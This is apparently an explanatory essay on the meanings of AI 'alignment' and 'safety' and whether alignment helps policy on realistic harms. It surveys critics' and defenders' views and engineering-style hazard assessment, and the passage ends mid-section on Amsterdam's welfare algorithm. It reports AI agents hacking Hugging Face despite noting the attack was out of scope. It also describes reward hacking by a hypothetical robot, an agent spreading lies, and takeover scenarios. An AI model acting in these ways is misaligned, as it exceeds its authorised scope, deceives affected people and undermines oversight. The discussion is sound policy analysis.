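# Is the Concept of AI Alignment Useful for Policy on Realistic Harms?

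## What do "alignment" and "safety" mean, and how did the two become linked?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend or value. Researchers also use the word for the result of that effort, so a system is aligned when its actions or aims match what some people intend or value. AI safety is the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, though many people in the field use "safety" to mean preventing one harm in particular, human extinction.

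Both "alignment" and "safety" are now used in debates about law and public policy. Critics say that alignment grew out of worry about machines escaping human control, and that policy based on it overlooks more likely harms such as discrimination, misuse and job loss. Defenders answer that ordinary chatbots already have alignment problems, and that policy should address severe risks before anyone can be certain of them. Much of the disagreement arises because "alignment" has changed its meaning at least twice since 2014 and the older meanings are still in use.

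### Trying to do what someone wants

The narrowest common definition of alignment, known as intent alignment, comes from Paul Christiano, who has led OpenAI's alignment team. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) wrote that an AI (A) is aligned with an operator (H) when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

The important word is "trying". Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who believes that the boss likes apples and goes out to buy some, when in fact the boss prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake and is still aligned, because the aim was to please the boss. An aligned assistant can misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. More knowledge would make for a better assistant, but in Christiano's sense it would not make for a more aligned one. (He does expect some effort at finding out: an aligned AI would weigh whether the choice of fruit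 matters enough to interrupt the boss and ask.)

Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise, and he is right about its weak points. Nobody knows quite what it means for software to have a motive. We can't assume that a system "wants" whatever its training rewarded, because the same reasoning would imply that people want as many children as possible, since evolution selected for reproduction. Christiano thinks "what H wants" is even harder to define precisely.

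Value alignment is broader and means that the system acts according to human values, however people choose them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who did much to spread the term, explains in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he uses "value" in the economist's sense of how desirable someone finds a thing, whether pizza or paradise. Many listeners take the word to mean moral values and ask who gave computer scientists the right to pick them. Russell now prefers to speak of human preferences.

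Intent alignment and value alignment can differ even in an ordinary request. A café owner might ask a chatbot for ten five-star reviews, each written as if by a different guest. A chatbot that writes ten convincing reviews is trying to do what the owner wants, so it is intent aligned with the owner. It may have done nothing wrong by the owner's values, but it fails value alignment if the values that count are those of the people who use the reviews to decide where to eat, or those of the honest café across the street. The company that developed the chatbot may also have wanted it to refuse, in which case it is aligned with its user's intent but not its developer's. Calling a system "aligned" is therefore incomplete without saying with whom, and whether that means their intentions or their values.

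The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), proposes another reading, in which alignment means "robust reasonable compliance" and has little to do with loving humanity. Whether the café owner gets the reviews then depends on what one counts as "reasonable".

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, traces the idea of alignment to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The word "alignment" entered the debate around 2014, and it is unclear who coined it.

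Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay for the website Edge.org, gave an early and clear statement of the problem. A designer gives a machine a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes so that the machine can rank them. The formula may not match the values of the human race, which are hard to pin down. A sufficiently capable machine will also tend to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help it finish whatever task it has. To support this argument, Russell notes that if a situation has *n* variables and the formula depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, a machine that optimises the formula will often push the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be terrible for them. For example, if a delivery service scores its vehicles on speed alone, they may waste fuel and endanger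 pedestrians.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that studied such risks, used Russell's statement to describe its own position. The problem was therefore associated from the start with people who worried about very capable machines. But Russell adds in his essay that engineers will have to solve value alignment even for relatively unintelligent systems that work among people, which both sides of the later dispute tend to forget.

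The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human machines, took up the word at about the same time. Christiano recalls in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* that MIRI's first paper to use the word called a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and seems to have defined the term only for machines smarter than humans. Christiano had been writing about "AI control" and switched to "alignment" in 2017, when MIRI proposed the word as a synonym for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "control problem". He then used it more narrowly, to mean only that a machine's aims do not diverge from its operator's. Locking a dangerous machine in a secure box would count as control but not as alignment in this sense. On AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, his stereotypical example of misalignment was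 an AI that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

In this setting, it was easy to link alignment to safety. If the danger is a machine that outclasses everybody and pursues the wrong goal, then getting the goal right removes most of the danger. Without such a machine, the link has to be argued for. The chatbot with the café reviews has the right goal from its owner's point of view, but people who rely on the reviews are still worse off.

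The meaning of "safety", meanwhile, was moving in the opposite direction, towards everyday engineering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined the subject as accidents, in which a system designed for some task produces harmful results that nobody expected. It listed five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

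- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
- *Reward hacking.* Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* It should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask people about every object on the floor.
- *Safe exploration.* It should experiment with ways of mopping, though never with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
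- *Distributional shift.* Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

These problems are harder to fix than they look. In the vase example, one could penalise the robot for every change to the room, but then it will also resist changes that other people make. One could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but this is a poor baseline when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box, because it could drop the box if it did nothing.

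Amodei and colleagues set two limits on their agenda that matter for policy. They left out superintelligent machines because they thought such extreme scenarios lead to needlessly speculative discussion. They also left out privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, though they said they strongly supported work on them. They used "safety" to mean preventing unintended harm from machines, so a burglar ordering the robot to unlock the back door falls outside the agenda. They expected the subject to grow, partly because of autonomy. A system that only makes recommendations to a person has limited means of doing harm, whereas one that runs an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct.

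Later surveys again defined safety more broadly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 survey that lists four unsolved problems of safety, including alignment with the designers' goals and the safety of the larger context in which a system operates. In this classification, alignment is one part of safety, and a well-aligned system could still operate in an unsafe context.

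### Chatbots and human ratings

Alignment became a widely known term in the industry because of a product problem. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it continued the user's text without necessarily doing what the user asked. It could translate "apple" into French, but the user had to write a text that the translation would complete, for instance by typing a list of fruits with their French names and leaving the last one blank.

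OpenAI's remedy was to train the model on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 requests. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used rankings from some 33,000 requests to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Last, the language model answered about 31,000 further requests without human involvement. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers wanted a model that was helpful (it helps users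 with their task), honest (it does not make things up or mislead) and harmless (it does no physical, psychological or social harm).

The training partly worked. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information that the user had supplied, the trained models' answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The trained models also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when instructed to be respectful, but they did not improve significantly on two standard tests of social bias. The bias result deserves more attention than it usually gets, because bias is one of the harms that critics of alignment care about most.

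Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that their method matched the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they declined to call these preferences "human values". In the terms above, helpfulness is intent alignment with the user, while harmlessness brings in the interests of third parties, as a small group of raters and researchers saw them.

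Christiano and John Schulman co-wrote both this paper and the cleaning-robot agenda six years earlier, but the meaning of alignment still changed. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) places the alignment problem wherever an AI's observed behaviour differs from what its designers intended or its users expected, and gives made-up facts and social bias as the main worries. This definition leaves out the AI's motive. If a chatbot invents a court case because it has no better information, that is an alignment failure by the 2025 definition, but by Christiano's it may be an honest mistake, like the apples. Jessica Dai, in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, objects that such alignment work often amounts to product development in disguise.

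### Krueger's complaint

David Scott Krueger, an AI professor who fears that AI could cause human extinction, gives one of the sharper accounts of the confusion between "alignment" and "safety" in a two-part blog essay published by early April 2026. He initiated the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to end the race to build superintelligence.

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes how the meaning of "safety" has changed. Krueger says that the people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 and broadened it to include such things as preventing self-driving car crashes, in order to make their own concern respectable. The broader meaning caught on so well that they had to popularise a new phrase, "AI existential safety", for their original concern. "AI safety" has since narrowed again and is often shorthand for existential safety,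 although official reports still use it more broadly. He adds that in the United States, the Trump administration and technology interests have tied the term to "wokeness" in order to dismiss it, and some people now say "AI security" instead. He quotes a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

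His account of the motive is, as he says, one participant's view. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he cites as an example, gives a different reason for staying with practical cases, namely precision. Both could be true. Either way, when a minister promises "AI safety", the audience cannot tell whether the promise is to reduce car crashes or to prevent human extinction.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* turns to "alignment", which Krueger considers the more dangerous word, and lists five confusions about it. First, people mix up alignment with assurance, the separate and perhaps harder task of finding out whether a system is aligned. When a company calls its model aligned, he says, it means that the model seems aligned to the company. Second, people speak of systems as either aligned or unaligned, although no system has ever been perfectly aligned and nobody knows how much alignment is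 enough. Third, they confuse a tool that behaves as intended, such as a translation app, with an agent that could safely be given control. Fourth, they assume that present methods will keep working for systems far more capable than today's. Fifth, they assume that solving the technical problem would rule out catastrophe, although somebody would still have to decide whose intentions or values the systems serve. Krueger had made a related point in his 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, where he argued that safety is expensive and its benefits are shared by everyone, so no single developer has enough reason to pay for it.

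Krueger worries that all five confusions make the situation look better than it is. That seems right for his list, but he does not discuss how confusion about the term can also make the situation look worse. Someone who reads that a chatbot is "misaligned" because it got a date wrong or was rude may picture a machine in revolt. A regulator could therefore underestimate or overestimate the danger. Krueger is also a little loose with the term, since he describes intent alignment as an AI behaving as intended but elsewhere insists that alignment concerns only what the AI wants.

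### Which harms are realistic?

The remaining terms describe kinds of harm. The café owner's fake reviews are an example of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. Intent alignment does not protect against misuse and may make it easier, because the system does as it is told.

Now suppose the owner gives a system the general task of improving the café's reputation, with access to email and a bank account, and goes on holiday. That system is an AI agent, meaning it pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with little human direction. If it starts posting lies about competitors, which the owner never wanted, that is an alignment failure by everyone's definition.

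Suppose instead that every café in town adopts such a system, each one operating legally and as instructed, and that after a few years customers can no longer find reliable information about where to eat. This is structural harm, which arises from the way people build, own and adopt AI across a society and can occur without a faulty system or a malicious user. Krueger gives a larger-scale example, which he and his co-authors call gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems become faithfully aligned with institutions such as companies, whose fundamental aim is profit, and ordinary people slowly lose influence.

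An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Krueger usually means extinction.

The last term to define is "realistic harm", and the whole dispute depends on it. A harm is realistic if it has already occurred, or if someone has shown its mechanism and it is likely within the period that a policy covers. Past harms are on record, but people disagree about which future harms are likely, with good reason, because the systems keep changing. Krueger recalls that before GPT-3 most AI researchers were not thinking about alignment, and many doubted that it was a real problem. Almost overnight, he says, the technical questions went from being "dismissed as nonsense" to being central to the field. He has a stake in this account because he had worked on those questions for years, but the paper by Ouyang and colleagues supports his main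 point. In it, OpenAI's own researchers describe the training objective of their flagship model as misaligned. The problem appeared only in a mild form, however, and a model that ignores instructions is weak evidence that one will seize resources.

Russell made the same case in a 2014 essay, using a story from physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. Russell notes that this proves nothing about AI, and experts have been right to dismiss a great many other ideas. But the story does show why a list of realistic harms should state when it was written. The list should also state the period it covers, because a one-year budget can reasonably leave out a harm that a law meant to last twenty years should cover.

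## What is the case that alignment sidelines likely harms?

The critique of alignment took its present form in 2023, when governments were starting to decide which AI harms they would act on. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that the letter also drew heartfelt criticism from other researchers who work on the risks of AI, who objected that it dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

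### A social problem treated as a technical one

That July, Snoswell (2023) raised the objection in *What is 'AI alignment'?*, published on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The EU was working on its AI law, Britain was planning a summit on AI safety, and Australia was asking for views on responsible AI. Snoswell saw these efforts as a chance to deal with bias, misuse and labour exploitation, and thought Silicon Valley's preoccupation with alignment and hypothetical future systems would mean missing it.

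He finds the concept poorly defined, since alignment researchers pursue vague aims such as "provably beneficial" systems or the prevention of human extinction. He also finds those aims narrow, because a superintelligent machine could meet them and still do immense harm. These complaints are somewhat in tension, since it is hard to say what a vague aim leaves out. But both fit how people use the word "alignment", which they define loosely and then often apply to a small set of technical problems.

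Snoswell gives more weight to the point that AI is social as well as technical. Making it safe means dealing with exploitative labour practices, misappropriated data, ecological damage and likely uses such as authoritarian surveillance, and better training methods address none of these. He thinks public debate and democratic institutions should decide which risks and values count, but treating safety as a technical problem leaves that decision to technologists. It also makes AI companies look like protectors of the public against rogue machines, although they build the systems that may do harm.

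Snoswell adds that alignment researchers are too alike. Many have ties to effective altruism and rationalism, two overlapping movements with a strong following in Silicon Valley, and few are women or members of other marginalised groups. Their similarity may help explain which harms they notice first, but it can't show that they are wrong about alignment. Snoswell's comparison with Pascal's wager is weaker. He says the mere possibility of a super-AGI (a machine far beyond human ability) convinces some people to devote all their efforts to alignment, much as the mere possibility of hell convinced Pascal to believe in God. This counts against arguments that rely on a tiny probability of extinction, but many people who worry about extinction think the probability is considerable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more carefully that nobody has good grounds for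 assigning a number to that probability.

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) is a letter in the journal *Science* by Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. It appeared shortly after the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They judged AI safety's technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI.

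On a sociotechnical view, an AI system's harms depend on the people and institutions around it as well as on the model. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points to the social, cultural and political realities that influence how well a system works and how it affects the public. In the case of the café owner's fake reviews, a researcher taking this view would study the review site's rules and the owner's incentives along with the chatbot.

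Lazar and Nelson accept that advanced AI may be dangerous in the future, but they disagree with the proposed protection. Lazar also wants engineers involved. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a workshop he helped run in November 2023, which brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he concluded that setting goals such as "safety" requires both deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

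### What companies do under the name of alignment

Snoswell complains that alignment researchers study machines that don't exist yet. Jessica Dai, in an essay in The Gradient, comes close to making the opposite complaint, that alignment work at the leading companies is about today's products. Both can be right, because "alignment" covers both kinds of work. If they are, someone denied a loan by a biased program has little to gain from either kind of work.

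Dai begins with the incentives of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may sincerely want to prevent catastrophe but also have to sell chatbots. Training on human ratings makes a chatbot seem more helpful, harmless and honest to the raters, and Dai compares this method to the focus groups companies have long used. It is easier to choose values that make a product generally useful than values that would prevent a disaster, and easier to average people's opinions than to deal with their disagreements.

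She also suspects that such training teaches a model to sound good without changing much underneath. She asked ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One invented "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen". Both made her shy, studious, diligent and frustrated by her parents' high expectations, though neither used a slur. Two answers are only an anecdote, but they agree with the finding of Ouyang and colleagues that training on ratings did not significantly improve results on two tests of social bias.

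People who fear superintelligence make the same point for their own reasons. One such essay, *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, warns that progress on making Claude friendly does not help make a superintelligence safe. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still quotes Dai's remark about product development as a leading criticism of the field.

The remark doesn't show that these methods fail to reduce harm. Seat belts can help sell cars and still save lives, and Dai herself says she isn't arguing that the methods will never help with concrete harms. She only finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main research directions suit the product so well. Testing that suspicion would require finding cases where the safer chatbot sells worse and seeing which one the company releases.

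Dai also argues that the sentence "AI might kill us all if it becomes too powerful" leaves out several conditions. People would also have to hand consequential decisions to algorithms and give AI systems direct access to resources such as the power grid. She thinks talk of all-powerful AI makes this more likely because it advertises the systems as fit to make such decisions.

Readers on Reboot, where the essay first appeared, replied that Dai had left out the main worry. They meant that an AI told to make paperclips might outwit the people who had confined it to that narrow task, without anyone having ceded power to it. Dai answered that she had always struggled to imagine how this would happen, and that somebody must have given the system instructions. One reader accepted this but said the instructions could be well meant and the AI could still end up with other goals.

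*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a later incident relevant to this exchange, in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it a "misalignment incident". One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but also that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded that they should continue. The incident partly supports the readers, because nobody had decided to entrust the agents with a break-in. It also partly supports Dai, because people had given the agents a task and the means to act, and a break-in is far less serious than extinction.

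Another reader disputed Dai's "we", arguing that when a company becomes more efficient by automating its decisions, its competitors come under pressure to follow, so keeping humans responsible takes effort and regulation. This seems only to shift the disagreement, and in Dai's favour. If competition drives companies to hand over decisions, then rules on which decisions an organisation may automate would protect people from both catastrophe and ordinary unfair decisions.

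### One word for six problems

Some of the criticism comes from people who work on alignment. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, wrote for the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI to serve human autonomy and flourishing, and drew on notes by his colleague Tushita Jha. He counts six problems that somebody or other calls "the alignment problem":

- preventing AI agents from taking over;
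- making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people;
- getting AI to solve problems as specified, or task reliability;
- making sure that AI strengthens human agency and doesn't erode it;
- teaching advanced agents what humans value;
- securing good outcomes for society in the long term.

Anyone who speaks of *the* alignment problem implicitly assumes that one of these problems is the key to the others. An engineer who gets a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably may report progress on alignment. Someone who fears a takeover may dismiss the same work as "safety-washed", meaning an ordinary improvement sold as safety. Grietzer would want both to explain how they think reliability and takeover are related, which they can avoid doing when they both just say "alignment".

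Grietzer focuses on a view he calls the Berkeley Model, after the university where it took shape. On this view, an advanced AI either has human values or tries to seize power, so teaching it human values would both prevent a takeover and secure a good future. He doubts both parts of this view. People can be kind to their friends without knowing everything their friends care about, so complete knowledge of someone's values may be unnecessary. It may also be insufficient, because a system can understand human values without caring about them.

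The picture also assumes a single machine with a single set of goals. Grietzer expects influential AI systems to combine a language model, its training on ratings, added software, an interface and the habits of users. Testing whether the model completes ethical sentences correctly reveals little about how the whole system will behave. Markets and bureaucracies will also shape it. One commenter suspected him of attacking a straw man, and Grietzer does say that the Berkeley Model has lost influence among technical researchers, though he thinks it still affects discussions of strategy.

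Unlike Snoswell, Grietzer also warns that an exclusive focus on current harms can blind policymakers to technical dangers. He gives a good example. Researchers who teach AI systems to understand social situations, perhaps to make them less offensive, may also make them better at deception and manipulation.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) develop Jha's earlier argument in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, where they describe three ideals. Task reliability means a system does what people want it to do. Social judiciousness means it doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover avoidance means it doesn't pursue harmful goals of its own. A recommendation program that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, is reliable but may be socially injudicious if it spreads falsehoods.

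Progress on one ideal can even set back another. Getting a chatbot to make up fewer facts clearly helps against misinformation, but somebody worried about AI takeover may object that it also makes the system more competent, and want specific countermeasures first. A minister who hears that a method "improves alignment" therefore doesn't know whether it makes the harm she has in mind more or less likely. Jha and colleagues advise researchers to name the harm precisely and to tell policymakers which meaning of "alignment" they intend.

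### What the two camps hold against each other

This is also a dispute between communities. Bristow and colleagues describe the two sides as stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment", and warn readers not to treat the stereotypes as accurate.

Researchers on the Ethics side say Alignment researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and rarely explain how those catastrophes would happen. They describe Alignment researchers as a cloistered group of mostly white, highly educated men who can worry about extinction because lesser harms seldom reach them. They also say that Alignment draws away money, students and regulators' attention, and that companies have punished employees who raised concerns about discrimination.

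People on the Alignment side complain that Ethics dismisses the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and with a good deal of name-calling, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect". They argue that if the danger is real, attending only to today's algorithms does nothing to prevent disaster. They also dispute that their work leaves Ethics short of resources.

Beneath this, Bristow and colleagues find several real differences. The two sides come from different academic cultures and disagree about how much developers can do to prevent harm. People in Alignment expect that autonomous agents beyond human control will eventually be possible, whereas people in Ethics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. People in Alignment tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while those in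 Ethics give priority to people who already carry most of the burdens. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement over how likely such agents are, but not the one over values. Still, both sides want stronger regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, so they often support the same policies.

In a note on language, Bristow and colleagues add their own criticism that "misalignment" is a euphemism when a biased automated decision affects someone's job prospects, credit score or criminal record. The word suggests two parts that are slightly out of line, whereas "discrimination" suggests a victim and, in many countries, a lawsuit. "Misalignment" can therefore understate an injustice, though it can also exaggerate a lesser problem, such as a rude chatbot, by implying that the machine is rebelling.

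### Three claims that can come apart

These texts contain at least three different claims, and critics tend to move between them without saying so. A hypothetical ministry uses software to rank job applicants. At the ministry's request, the software marks people down for gaps in their employment, and as a result many mothers rank low.

The omission claim, as one might call it, is that the concept of alignment leaves out likely harms. Officials who equate safety with intent alignment would see nothing wrong here, because the software does what the ministry wants. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. The officials may know about the mothers, but the staff who could have investigated are busy with a report on superintelligence. The remedy claim is that thinking in terms of alignment leads to the wrong solutions. The officials know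 about the problem and have the money, but they spend it on retraining the software when a right of appeal, or a rule on which criteria an employer may use, would do more good.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. A definition of alignment that leaves out job loss does little damage if a labour ministry is already dealing with it. A government could adopt a definition that covers discrimination and still spend its whole budget on preventing an AI takeover. Or it could define safety broadly and fund work on present harms generously, but spend the money on training better models when the problems require better-run institutions.

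Testing the claim that alignment omits likely harms requires looking at how alignment is defined and at what people who use those definitions study. The claim is true of intent alignment, because a system can meet that definition while writing fake reviews or helping an employer discriminate, if that is what its user wants. But it is false of social judiciousness, under which Jha and colleagues include inequality, misinformation and malicious use. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) widens the concept further, to include who gets to set a system's objectives and who bears the risk when they fail.

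Großmann warns that if alignment is defined so widely that every harmful outcome counts as misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone who looked only at consequences would have to call the system misaligned in retrospect. Großmann wants people to set the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

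His rule helps with some likely harms. The ministry could specify beforehand that its software must not disadvantage mothers, and then test it. It would still have to decide whom to consult, since, as Bristow and colleagues point out, disadvantaged people may have learned to lower their expectations, and software that matched their stated wishes would not serve them well. But the ministry's approach has no equivalent for job loss across an economy, where there is no such target to specify because every system involved may be working as it should. The omission claim is therefore most convincing for structural harm.

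The distraction hypothesis needs a different kind of evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. This doesn't show that anyone else lost money, since a funder worried about catastrophe might never have paid for research on biased hiring. Likewise, the companies that cut their trust and safety teams may have done so to save money, regardless of any interest in alignment. A proper test would compare funding, press coverage and legislation on present harms before and after concern about extinction rose. Bristow and colleagues call for such tests, and researchers have begun to run them.

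To assess the remedy claim, one would take a particular harm and compare what reduces it. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper argues that alignment is enough to prevent catastrophe only if no catastrophe arises from AI's effects on society as a whole and the people who control the AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion from her field, where doing what the designer intended has never meant that a system is safe.

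Casper's condition about the people in control is more troublesome for alignment research, because successful alignment may make matters worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) believe that a misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system aligned with human goals is also useful to people with terrible goals. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and look to other technical safeguards and especially good governance for further protection. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people could deliberately use alignment methods for censorship.

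Critics also say that the alignment framing hides who is responsible. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that talk of "misaligned" AI as a threat to human survival helps developers evade accountability. More research on machines is the obvious remedy for harm caused by a machine's unexpected behaviour, but a fine may be the remedy when the cause is a company's choice of data or its decision to release a product early. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human ratings, similarly recommends that people decide what counts as safe in the place where they use a system, and that organisations and institutions change along with the model.

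None of these critics calls for alignment research to stop. Snoswell accepts that it may be useful but objects to the framing. Dai says she isn't suggesting that people shouldn't work on it, and Großmann calls alignment "an important form of risk control". The censorship paper gives the most concrete reason to continue, citing reported cases of people who died by suicide after talking with chatbots that were poorly aligned or not aligned at all. Better model training is at least part of the right remedy for such harms, so the remedy claim can't be true of every likely harm.

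Some supporters of alignment partly agree with the critics. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) acknowledges that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value and that it can backfire. It suggests that governments and other public-interest bodies specifically support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. This nearly turns Dai's complaint into a rule for public spending. A ministry that followed it might fund research on stopping an agent from exceeding its instructions, and leave companies to pay for making their chatbots more pleasant to talk to.

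## Is an AI system safe if it does what its makers and users want?

Engineers who design aircraft and cars recognized long before anyone wrote about AI alignment that a system can do what its makers and users want and still be unsafe. In their discipline, system safety, they look for hazards in the whole system in use, including its operators and surroundings. Khlaaf (2023) applied this approach to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argues that AI researchers have confused what a system is for with whom it might hurt, which engineers treat as separate questions.

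### Requirements and hazards

Khlaaf defines a system requirement as what a system must do "to satisfy intent or stakeholders' needs". She reasons that intentions and needs are subjective human values, so value alignment is one kind of system requirement. Safety means preventing a system from affecting its environment in a harmful way, usually to protect people, nature or property.

Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that is required to get into the correct lane for its next turn. A car that always managed this would be doing what its passengers and manufacturer want, but it might cut in front of a lorry. Khlaaf therefore adds a safety requirement. The car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. (For braking, that means losing about 7 km/h every second.) Few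 passengers would think to ask for this requirement, which an engineer arrives at by considering who else is on the road.

On this view, harm can come from the intent itself or from a failed attempt to carry it out. The ministry in the previous section caused the first kind when it told its software to mark down gaps in employment. Khlaaf complains that developers have excused themselves from looking for this kind of harm by treating "the system does what we meant" as a safety measure. She thinks they need to look for harm even when the intent is good, because complex systems used on a large scale fail in ways nobody has explored.

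Khlaaf also defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, and its risk as a combination of the harm's severity and likelihood. Her example is a language model whose text is biased for or against certain groups. She rates the severity as "critical", since the result could be injury to several people or serious errors affecting many, and the likelihood as "occasional", which she puts between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

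Khlaaf prefers to start from hazards rather than from accidents, as Amodei and colleagues did, because it is often hard to connect a particular failure to an accident. She also warns against borrowing methods from hardware. Mechanical parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically because of its design, and keeps failing until someone changes it. Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

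### Stating where a system may be used

Khlaaf's remedy comes from self-driving cars, where engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular design against particular standards rather than a "generic" aircraft. Khlaaf thinks it equally unproductive to begin by asking whether a general AI model is safe for every conceivable task.

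She would have assessors take one use at a time and work through five headings:

- the field of application, such as medicine or law;
- the people involved, including those whom the system judges and those whose data trained it;
- the route by which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability;
- assets, such as money and confidential data.

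The assessors list the hazards under each heading and those that arise when headings interact. They rate each hazard's severity on a four-step scale from catastrophic to minor and its frequency on a five-step scale from frequent to improbable. Any action that would lower the risk becomes a safety requirement. Then they rate the hazards again and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk is left.

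One of Khlaaf's worked examples is a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. If its training data include too few patients with darker skin, it may classify such patients' cancers as harmless. She rates this hazard as critical and probable. Everyone involved, from the manufacturer to the patient, may want a correct diagnosis, so asking about their intentions would not uncover the problem.

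Khlaaf acknowledges that the method has a large gap because nobody yet knows how to determine the likelihood of many AI failures. She leaves that task to future research. An assessor can often say that a hazard is serious, but rating its likelihood as "occasional" or "remote" may be little more than a guess.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A welfare system in Amsterdam shows what careful people can achieve with a risky use of AI. The city began designing it in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. With the help of an algorithm, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better, and it hoped to spare people entitled to welfare from needless investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Dutch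 Algorithm Register.

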